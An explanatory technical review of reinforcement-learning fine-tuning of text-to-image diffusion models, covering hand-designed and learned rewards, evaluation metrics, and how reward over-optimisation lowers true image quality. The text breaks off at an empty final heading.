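# Hand-designed rewards for fine-tuning image generators: how they are gamed and how safety trades against fidelity

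## How an image generator is trained against a reward

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and it learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. Users usually want something more specific. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that such models get object counts and colours wrong, sometimes produce explicit or violent pictures that nobody asked for, and can produce blurry images.

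Reinforcement learning is one way to correct a generator after this first training. The generator makes images, a reward function scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring images. The reward function is a rule or a second model that gives each image a number, usually taking the prompt into account. Many reward functions are hand-designed, meaning that the designer fixes a criterion, such as a small file size or a low score from a nudity detector, before training starts. The generator then gets better at whatever the reward function measures, which may not be what the designer intended.

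### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, developers take a clean image, written $x_0$, and add random noise in small steps until after $T$ steps only static remains ($x_T$). The network receives a partly ruined image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict the noise that went in. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure static; at each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) removes part of it and, in many versions, adds a little fresh randomness. After some tens of steps a picture is left. In symbols, each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell curve:

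$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ for the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ for the centre of the curve, which the network computes, and $\sigma_t$ for the amount of fresh noise. The early, noisy steps determine the picture's layout, and the later ones fill in texture and edges.

A text encoder converts the prompt into numerical vectors, which the denoising network takes as an extra input at every step. The prompt's influence tends to be weak on its own, so most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. With a guidance weight of 5, the sampler uses five times the first prediction minus four times the second.

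Stable Diffusion, which is used in much of the research on rewards, is a family of diffusion models first released in 2022, with weights that anyone can download. The models denoise a compressed version of a picture rather than its pixels. An autoencoder compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each (the "latent"), the model denoises that grid, and a decoder expands the result into a full picture. The compression reduces the amount of data to denoise by a factor of 48, which is a large part of why university groups can afford to experiment with the model.

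### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a series of states, taking an action in each and collecting rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) fits image generation into this scheme. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, less noisy image. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the diffusion model. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x_0, c)$, the score of the finished picture $x_0$ given the prompt $c$.

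The process is split into steps because the probability of a single step is easy to compute from a bell curve with a known centre and width. Computing the probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image is intractable, because it requires adding up all the noisy paths that lead to that image. An older method, reward-weighted regression, does not use the steps. It retrains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to images with high rewards. That loss only approximates the probability of the finished image. Black and colleagues compared this method with their own, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), on three rewards: small JPEG files, large JPEG files, and a predictor of aesthetic ratings. DDPO scored higher on all three for the same number of reward evaluations.

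DDPO estimates the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make the step just taken more probable. For a bell curve, this change moves the predicted centre towards the noisy image that the sampler drew. The factor $r(x_0, c)$ scales this change. The sum runs over all the denoising steps of one image (Black and colleagues used 50), and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many images made by the current model.

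The formula uses only the reward's final score, so any procedure that returns a number will work, including a JPEG encoder or a person typing in scores. This makes hand-designed rewards easy to plug in. The signal is coarse, however, because all 50 steps of an image receive the same score, whether they helped or not. Only averaging over many images separates the useful steps from the rest. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round and trained for about 50,000 images in total.

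Two refinements make the method usable. The formula holds only for images from the current weights, so strictly the trainer would have to discard each batch after a single update. To get several updates out of a batch, DDPO multiplies each term by an importance weight:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}$$

If the updated model is 1.2 times as likely to take a step as the model that made the image, that step's weight $\rho_t$ is 1.2. These weights become unreliable when the two models differ too much, so DDPO clips them. Once an update has moved $\rho_t$ more than a set margin from 1 in the direction the reward favours, that step stops contributing. Black and colleagues needed a margin as small as 0.0001, whereas 0.2 is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

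The other refinement is normalisation. A raw aesthetic score of 6 means little in itself, because some prompts yield high scores whatever the model does. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, subtracts the one and divides by the other. Suppose four images for one prompt score as follows, with a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.94:

| Image | Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
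|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.07 |
| B | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D | 7.5 | +1.5 | +1.60 |

Training now makes the steps that produced D more likely and those that produced A and B less likely, and leaves C's alone. The normalised reward, usually called the advantage, depends only on how the images compare with one another. If the rewards had been 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.05, the last column would be the same. Normalisation therefore lets a difference of a few hundredths of a point, which may be only a quirk of the scorer, affect training as strongly as a much larger difference would.

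The effects of this training also extend to prompts it doesn't use. Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts describing an animal doing an activity, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never managed some of these, so on their own they would have given the trainer almost nothing to reinforce. The model improved on them because gains on easier prompts carried over. It also did better on animals and activities outside the training set.

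### Following the slope of the reward

DDPO uses only the score each image receives. If the reward function is a neural network, training can also use backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing how a small change in each weight affects an output) to find how the score would respond to a change in any pixel, and from there to a change in any weight of the generator. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a method called Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, or DRaFT. DRaFT treats the whole chain of noise, denoising steps, picture and score as one function and adjusts the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score.

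Backpropagating through 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradients can explode. They therefore backpropagated through only the last $K$ steps, and $K = 1$ made the most efficient use of computation. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds noise to the finished image to make several noisy copies, repeats the last step on each copy and sums the gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation.

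On the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT reached high scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues took their DDPO figures from correspondence with its inventors, which made the comparison fairer because the results in the original DDPO paper came from a buggy implementation. DRaFT needs a reward with a usable slope, which a count of detected objects or a person's yes-or-no verdict lacks. Designers can often substitute a smooth approximation, as Clark and colleagues did for image compressibility. If the reward is flawed, the faster training also means that the generator learns to exploit the flaws sooner.

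### Comparing images within a group

Many newer generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion. The noisy image is a weighted average of picture and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the picture and $x_1$ is pure noise. The network learns the velocity from picture to noise, $x_1 - x_0$, and generation follows it backwards. The starting noise determines the whole path, but reinforcement learning needs variation between attempts and a probability for each step.

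*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed the obstacle by adding noise at each step and correcting the velocity so that the distribution of noisy images at every moment stays the same as in the original model. Each step is then a draw from a bell curve again, so importance weights and clipping apply. The paper combined this change with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the trainer computes each image's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the table above. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original.

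GRPO is thus closely related to DDPO. In practice, they differ in how they get the average that each image's reward is compared with. DDPO keeps a running average for each prompt, which is only meaningful if the prompt returns many times. This suits the small prompt sets that Black and colleagues used, which had a few hundred prompts at most. GRPO uses the average of a group of images made from the same prompt, so a prompt can appear just once and the training set can be much larger (Liu and colleagues had 20,000 prompts for one task). Liu and colleagues also found that images made in 10 steps are good enough to learn from, even if the finished model uses 40, which considerably reduces the computation in each round.

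A more recent alternative, DiffusionNFT, does not use step probabilities. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the trainer adds noise to finished images, then adjusts the network's velocity predictions towards images with high advantages and away from those with low ones.

### The usual measures

Three measures recur in this research. Two assess prompt alignment (how closely the image follows the prompt), and one assesses fidelity (the image's quality and realism).

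The **CLIP score** measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network trained on pairs of images and captions to map both into the same vector space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, so a higher value means a closer match. Researchers scale it differently (some multiply by 2.5, some by 100), so only values from the same study are safely comparable. The score captures relations between objects only crudely. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) complains that an image can score highly even when the generator has confused "a boy under a bee" with "a bee under a boy".

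The **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** measures fidelity across a whole set of images. An image-recognition network converts thousands of real and generated pictures into feature vectors. The analyst computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set and then the distance between the two:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

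The subscripts stand for real and generated. A lower FID is better, and a model that makes beautiful but near-identical pictures scores badly because its images vary too little. *WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat Vision group, reports values between 9.87 and 27.63 for the same small generator trained on top of five different autoencoders, with 50,000 samples each. FID does not take the prompt into account. It also cannot grade a single picture, so it is a poor fit for the per-image rewards above.

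GenEval tests prompt alignment with short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, colours, positions, and the right attribute on the right object. An object detector finds the items in the image, and a program checks them against the prompt. The overall score is the fraction correct. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.43 overall and 0.04 on positions, according to a comparison that Liu and colleagues compiled. Their training raised the overall score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95.

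Liu and colleagues used GenEval's checks as the reward and its templates to write the training prompts, though they removed the test prompts. Their score of 0.95 therefore shows that the model learned the task it was trained on, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model handles other kinds of prompts. Small differences between papers' scores are also weak evidence that one method is better, since *PromptRL* (2026) reports 0.92 for Liu and colleagues' method and 0.97 for its own.

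### Where practice stands

Many of the controlled studies, including those that introduced DDPO and DRaFT, use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which are old models. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025, scores 0.87 on GenEval, twice the score of version 1.5. Some newer experiments use later versions. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), for example, uses Stable Diffusion 3, and *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses version 3.5 Medium. The failures that researchers documented on the early versions may well recur in stronger generators, but there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size or to appear after the same amount of training.

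Developers of leading models now routinely use reinforcement learning as the last stage of training, and several have published their rewards. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues trained three text-to-image scorers, for alignment with the prompt, aesthetics, and the look of people in portraits. Each is a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) fine-tuned to predict human annotators' scores. Tencent's group used four rewards for WeLM-Image: alignment, aesthetics, the rendering of written text, and "visual naturalness", which penalises plastic-looking skin and similar signs of synthetic origin. Both teams normalise each reward separately within a group so that the one with the widest numerical range doesn't dominate the sum. To save effort, both also drop prompts on which the original model's images all score about the same, since the model would learn little from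 them. This should also remove many of the near-ties whose small differences normalisation would exaggerate.

These systems still use hand-designed rewards, mainly for text rendering, where a program can read the letters in the image and compare them with the letters the prompt asked for. *Lance* (2026) uses a text-recognition program as the reward for its entire reinforcement learning stage. *Mage-Flow* (2026) combines a text check of this kind with evaluators for aesthetics and meaning, and routes each prompt to exactly one of them.

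Qwen-Image-2.0 gives the clearest picture of how much this stage achieves, because Xu and colleagues tested the model before and after it. The model's overall score on an automated benchmark rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100, while the best model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, scored 64.69. In blind votes between pairs of images, its Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. By the usual Elo formula, the later version would win about 61% of votes against the earlier one. The improvement is moderate, and most of the model's quality comes from earlier training.

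Findings from small models do not always hold for larger ones. Black and colleagues found that using classifier-free guidance to generate images but not in the weight updates led to rapid deterioration, so they used it in both. When Xu and colleagues used guidance in both on Qwen-Image-2.0, the images became incoherent. Training was stable when they used guidance only to generate images, the setup Black and colleagues had rejected. The models and algorithms differ in so many ways that the cause of these opposite results is hard to identify.

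ByteDance's *Seedream 4.0* (2025) mentions a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback without describing its rewards, and the reward models behind HunyuanImage 3.0 are proprietary. None of the text-to-image rewards listed by the developers of Qwen-Image-2.0, WeLM-Image and Mage-Flow is for safety. Developers can also handle safety without a reward, by filtering the training data, the prompt or the finished picture.

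## What counts as a hand-designed reward

A reward is hand-designed if a designer decides what makes an image good and fixes that criterion before training. This excludes rewards based on people's judgements of actual images and rewards that change as new images come in during training. Researchers call rewards for image generators "heuristic", "predefined" or "learned", but they don't all define these terms in the same way.

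| | Fixed before training | Updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion from the designer | JPEG file size; pixel checks; object detectors for count and position; nudity classifiers; a description of the image compared with the prompt | Rare, since designers tend to rewrite their rules between training runs |
| Criterion from people's judgements | LAION aesthetic predictor; ImageReward; HPS; PickScore | Rewards built from online human feedback, such as HERO |

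The source of the criterion affects how fully the reward can capture what people want. Whether the reward is fixed or changes during fine-tuning matters once the generator starts making images unlike any the reward was built for, because a fixed reward still scores them by the old standard.

### Rules, detectors and written questions

The size of a JPEG file is a very simple reward, and it doesn't depend on the prompt. Black and colleagues kept every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, so that file size depended only on how well the picture compressed. The reward is negative file size if the aim is small files, and file size itself if the aim is large ones. JPEG uses fewer bytes for smooth areas than for fine detail, so rewarding small files favours plain pictures and rewarding large files favours busy ones.

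Checking a prompt without any neural network is harder, but possible if the pictures are simple enough. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, wrote prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. Their program finds the pixels of each colour, groups touching pixels into objects, works out each object's shape from its outline and matches the objects to the prompt. A short Python function then checks each requirement. For "left of", it takes the average horizontal position of each group of objects, computes the distance $\delta$ by which the first group lies to the left of the second, and compares $\delta$ with a required margin $m$. The requirement passes if $\delta \ge m$, and the function also gives partial credit:

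$$q = \min\!\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \delta/m)\big)$$

With a margin of 40 pixels, a group 30 pixels to the left fails the check but earns 0.75 credit. The training reward is a weighted sum of these credits, with a fixed weight for each type of requirement. Li and colleagues multiply the sum by a penalty factor so that the generator can't gain reward by meeting one easy requirement but not the rest.

Colour masks don't work on a photograph of dogs in a park, so most rewards for count and position rely on an object detector, a neural network that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture. The designer's rule is then applied to the boxes. For "three dogs", it counts the boxes labelled "dog"; for "a dog left of a bench", it compares the positions of the two boxes. The GenEval checks described above work this way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong,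 Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes the object's name as text and so isn't limited to a fixed list of categories.

A reward that uses a detector to count dogs is still hand-designed, because the designer decided that the number of dogs should determine the score. The detector learned from human labels, but those labels recorded only where the dogs were and did not rate the picture's quality. The detector's mistakes also become part of the reward, and they can grow as generators change. Li and colleagues note that GenEval's successor uses a vision-language model instead of the detector because the detector's scores had drifted away from human judgements on stronger generators.

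Nudity classifiers have a similar structure. NudeNet, which researchers often use, detects body parts and labels each one as exposed or covered, with a confidence score. The filter released with Stable Diffusion instead compares the picture's CLIP vector with the vectors of a fixed list of concepts and blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. A designer can turn either tool into a reward by subtracting points for a high confidence or giving zero to every flagged picture. Classifiers for violence and other harmful content can be made into rewards the same way.

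In each case the categories and thresholds define what the designer considers safe, and these are open to dispute. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) told annotators to allow nudity in paintings and sculpture if the prompt called for a work of art, and to count nudity as a violation if the picture showed real people. A classifier that receives only the picture cannot apply the part of this rule that depends on the prompt.

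A more flexible design uses a vision-language model. Black and colleagues gave each picture to LLaVA, an open model of this kind, with the question "what is happening in this image?" They then compared the answer with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. BERTScore turns every word into a vector that reflects its context. The version that Black and colleagues used, called recall, finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

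$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_n$ are the vectors of the prompt's words and the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are those of the description. If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA describes a dolphin in the sea, "dolphin" matches well but "bike" matches poorly. The formula averages only over the prompt's words, so it doesn't directly penalize things in the picture that the prompt didn't ask for. The reward also depends on what LLaVA detects and includes in its description.

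### Rewards that rest on people's judgements

The LAION aesthetic predictor comes from a non-profit organisation that compiles open datasets for machine learning. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a model of how people answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It takes the CLIP vector $e(x)$ of a picture, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

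$$s(x) = \mathbf{w}\cdot e(x) + b$$

Like the file-size reward, this score ignores the prompt.

Black and colleagues put the training data at 176,000 human ratings. That figure matches only the collection of AI-generated pictures, one of three sources that Schuhmann lists for the second version of the predictor. The others are 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of the data varies a great deal. The contest photographs have about 210 ratings each, whereas the AI-generated pictures average 1.2, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for those pictures. Training a generator on this reward also steers it toward a rather specific taste. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on a large collection of paintings, 208 of the 214 works by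 Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 Picassos.

ImageReward, HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are preference models, which learn from people's choices between images for the same prompt. Each takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. The difference between two images' scores for the same prompt predicts which one people would choose, but a single score means little by itself.

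PickScore has the same form as the CLIP score. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, multiply the prompt's vector by the image's vector and scale the result, after retraining CLIP on users' choices. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network for images and text, and combines the features of the two before a small network reduces them to a score. The first two versions of HPS also retrain CLIP. For the third, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, switched to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and had it estimate the uncertainty of each score as well. The data behind these models has grown quickly:

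| Model | Starting network | Human comparisons | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v1 | CLIP | about 25,000 | Users of an image generator |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892, on 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747, on 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of a web app |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | about 798,000 | Annotators |
| HPS v3 | Qwen2-VL | about 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users |

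Preference models predict people's choices about as accurately as another person would, though neither is very accurate. On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (which scores above 50% because ties earn half a point). The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess what a stranger wanted from the prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports 83.3% for its own model on its own test set, where one person's choice matches another's 78.1% of the time.

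The LAION predictor did no better than chance on Kirstain and colleagues' test but reached 76.8% on HPS v2's. The HPS v2 set covers a wider range of images, so general attractiveness probably separates good pictures from bad ones there. Attractiveness helps much less when a user chooses between two similar attempts at the same idea.

### Borderline cases

Black and colleagues call training on the LAION predictor reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the predictor learned from human ratings. The criterion does come from people, but they rated contest photographs and the output of early generators, not the pictures that Black and colleagues' model made during training. The predictor also reflects some of the taste of its designer, Schuhmann. He tried several networks and kept the linear one because he liked its rankings best, although some of the others predicted the ratings slightly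 more accurately. According to Taylor and colleagues, he chose the mix of datasets in the same way.

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of ImageReward. Annotators compared the images, but Xu, Liu and colleagues had told them how to resolve the most common conflict, with fidelity and harmlessness usually outweighing a closer match with the prompt. It still makes sense to class the aesthetic predictor and the preference models as learned, since people's judgements determine most of what they measure. Like hand-designed rewards, however, they are fixed.

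Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, focus mainly on this shared property. They group "predefined heuristic reward functions" with "pretrained reward models" and contrast both with online human feedback, which people give on the current model's images during training. They argue that both kinds of fixed reward are hard to obtain when the goal is personal or culturally specific. HERO's own reward changes with each batch of human labels, which puts it in the bottom right of the grid. Hong and colleagues use "predefined" just as broadly, for preference models as well as detectors, so in both papers the word covers more than just hand-designed rewards.

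Combinations are harder to place. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, start with a preference model trained on about 5 million votes. They add a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what the prompt asks for, and another about unwanted additions. In simplified form, the total for an image is

$$R = z_{\text{preference}} + z_{\text{faithfulness}} + g\, z_{\text{constraint}}$$

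where each $z$ is a score normalised over the batch. The switch $g$ is 1 if a language model has classed the prompt as one to follow strictly, and 0 otherwise. Further rules cancel a positive preference score when a detector finds a known fault, such as garbled text that nobody requested.

All the weights are 1, so the formula counts one standard deviation of popularity exactly as much as one of faithfulness to the prompt. That is a design choice, since no voter expressed that view. A weighted sum of learned rewards is therefore still partly hand-designed, and a fault in the trained generator can come from either the learned rewards or the weights.

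When a reward comes from asking a vision-language model a written question, the designer writes the question and the model supplies the answer. Black and colleagues point out that any question could in principle be used. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) splits the prompt into sub-questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the reward. These rewards are hand-designed in that the designer decides what to ask, though a language model often words the individual questions. Ban and colleagues, for example, had Gemini write 182,000 faithfulness questions for 10,000 prompts.

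Human judgements can also shape the question put to a model. For ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrote the instruction repeatedly until it separated flawed from sound pictures in a set of about 200 labelled examples. The criterion is mostly Hong and colleagues' own, because they chose to look for flaws and the labels refined the wording. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns both a set of written rules and their weights from human preference data. It belongs with the preference models because its criterion comes from that data, although its rules read like a designer's checklist.

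### The case for fixing the criterion in advance

Defenders of hand-designed rewards argue mainly that they are efficient and give engineers control. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible. A program always gives the same output the same score, uses almost no compute, and doesn't require running a second model alongside the first. Engineers also know what the program computes, so they can work out what the training is pushing the model towards. If a generator learns something odd from the "left of" check, anyone can read the function and recalculate the score by hand.

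Such rewards also need no new labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues spent two months collecting annotations for ImageReward, and Hiranaka and colleagues say a new reward model usually needs more than 100,000 training samples. Li and colleagues, by contrast, can generate as many prompts and matching checks as they like, at any level of difficulty. Black and colleagues offered their LLaVA reward as a replacement for human labelling.

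Hand-designed rewards can also target properties that prompts cannot control. People rarely caption a picture with its file size, so a generator never learns to connect the two, and asking for a small file in the prompt has no effect. A reward can measure the size directly. The same should hold for any measurable property that captions leave out.

Training on a narrow reward, simple enough to inspect fully and check by program, can improve even pictures that the reward could not score. Li and colleagues have the best evidence for this. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on easy prompts about coloured shapes, and its GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.73, mostly through better positions and counts of ordinary objects. On 160 everyday prompts, annotators preferred its pictures to the original model's 71.6% of the time. However, its aesthetic score fell slightly, and the study covers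 only one generator and one training method.

These advantages weaken as neural networks compute more of the reward. A file-size reward has all of them. A detector is repeatable and takes little compute, but nobody can read off why it missed the third dog. With a vision-language model, the designer can inspect the question but not the reasons for the answer, and has to run a large model for every image. *What Broke & Why* also claims that a program can't be swayed by flattering images as a learned scorer can. The claim is fair but limited, since Li and colleagues still needed their penalty factor to keep the generator from pursuing the easiest points.

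The main limit of hand-designed rewards is that a program can't check many goals. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges this for open-ended helpfulness in language models, and beauty and realism in pictures are no easier to check. A designer who wants to reward them has to choose something measurable that usually accompanies them, or use a model of other people's judgements.

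## Reward hacking and over-optimisation defined

A proxy for good pictures is something measurable that usually accompanies them. All the rewards described so far, including the preference models, are proxy rewards, because none measures exactly what people want from a picture. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy by exploiting its flaws, with worse results on the true goal. Over-optimisation means training on the proxy past the point where results on the true goal start to get worse. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, including *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The formal definitions are narrower and differ in which models they compare.

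### What makes a proxy hackable

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In image generation the policy is the generator, and $J(\pi)$ stands for the average reward of the images that generator $\pi$ makes. A proxy is hackable if there are two generators $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

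$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress on the proxy but is a step backwards on the true goal.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms raises its reward while lowering the true value. If it is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true value is lower.

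Unlike this robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't, an image generator makes different pictures with different probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that the conditions are much stricter when a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so useless. Ranking individual pictures correctly is not enough. Suppose three pictures have true values of 0, 1 and 4, and the proxy scores them 0, 3 and 4, which preserves their order. A generator that makes the best picture half the time and the worst picture the other half averages 2 on both measures. One that always makes the middle picture scores 3 on the proxy but only 1 in true value.

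Almost any usable reward is therefore hackable in this sense, so we learn little about a particular reward by calling it hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also covers cases where excellent behaviour happens to earn a low proxy score, and training on the proxy would rarely find such behaviour. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice.

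*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained model with the one it started from. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the original model's outputs, which excludes rewards that were never sensible, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same threshold to image generators, with the model before fine-tuning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the reference. By this standard, a generator can be over-optimised without having hacked its reward if its pictures are worse than they were earlier in training but still better than the original model's.

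### The rise and fall of true quality

The best-known measurement of over-optimisation comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

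They measured how far the language model had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Here $p_0(x)$ and $p(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ before and after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model produces more of what the original rarely produced. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

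$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, and each formula has its own values for them. True quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality rose further before it fell. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

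Later work on language models supports the general pattern, though its shape differs somewhat. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Up to a constant, raising $K$ above $\log M$ brings no more benefit, and ten times as much data raises that limit only slightly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that an independent score can also fall when the reward is a checklist, which is closer to a hand-designed reward. On medical questions, that score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

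An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. If the errors are bad enough, quality can also decline from the start.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the closest image equivalent in *DiT-Reward*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large using their own preference model as the reward. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded its pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The reward climbed from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both judges' scores had peaked. Flaws were visible by about step 1,020. In a parallel run with HPS v3 as the reward, GPT-5's average score was 7.18, below the original model's 7.29, while Gemini's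 was 6.61, slightly above the original's 6.53.

The rise and fall also occurs in a fairly recent image generator, but the measurement is rougher than in language models. The judges are AI models, and their scores conflict on whether the HPS v3 run was any improvement. Yang and colleagues also plot quality against training steps rather than KL divergence and fit no formula, so their curve can't be used to predict where another generator's quality would peak.

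Two more studies found that a rising reward can come with declines in other measures. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its LAION aesthetic score, using a method meant to prevent hacking. Other metrics held up until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then fell slightly. *CoRe* (2026) tracked a video generator over 1,000 steps of training against a fixed reward model. The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of how much the videos move fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones.

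### Why more pressure turns a good proxy bad

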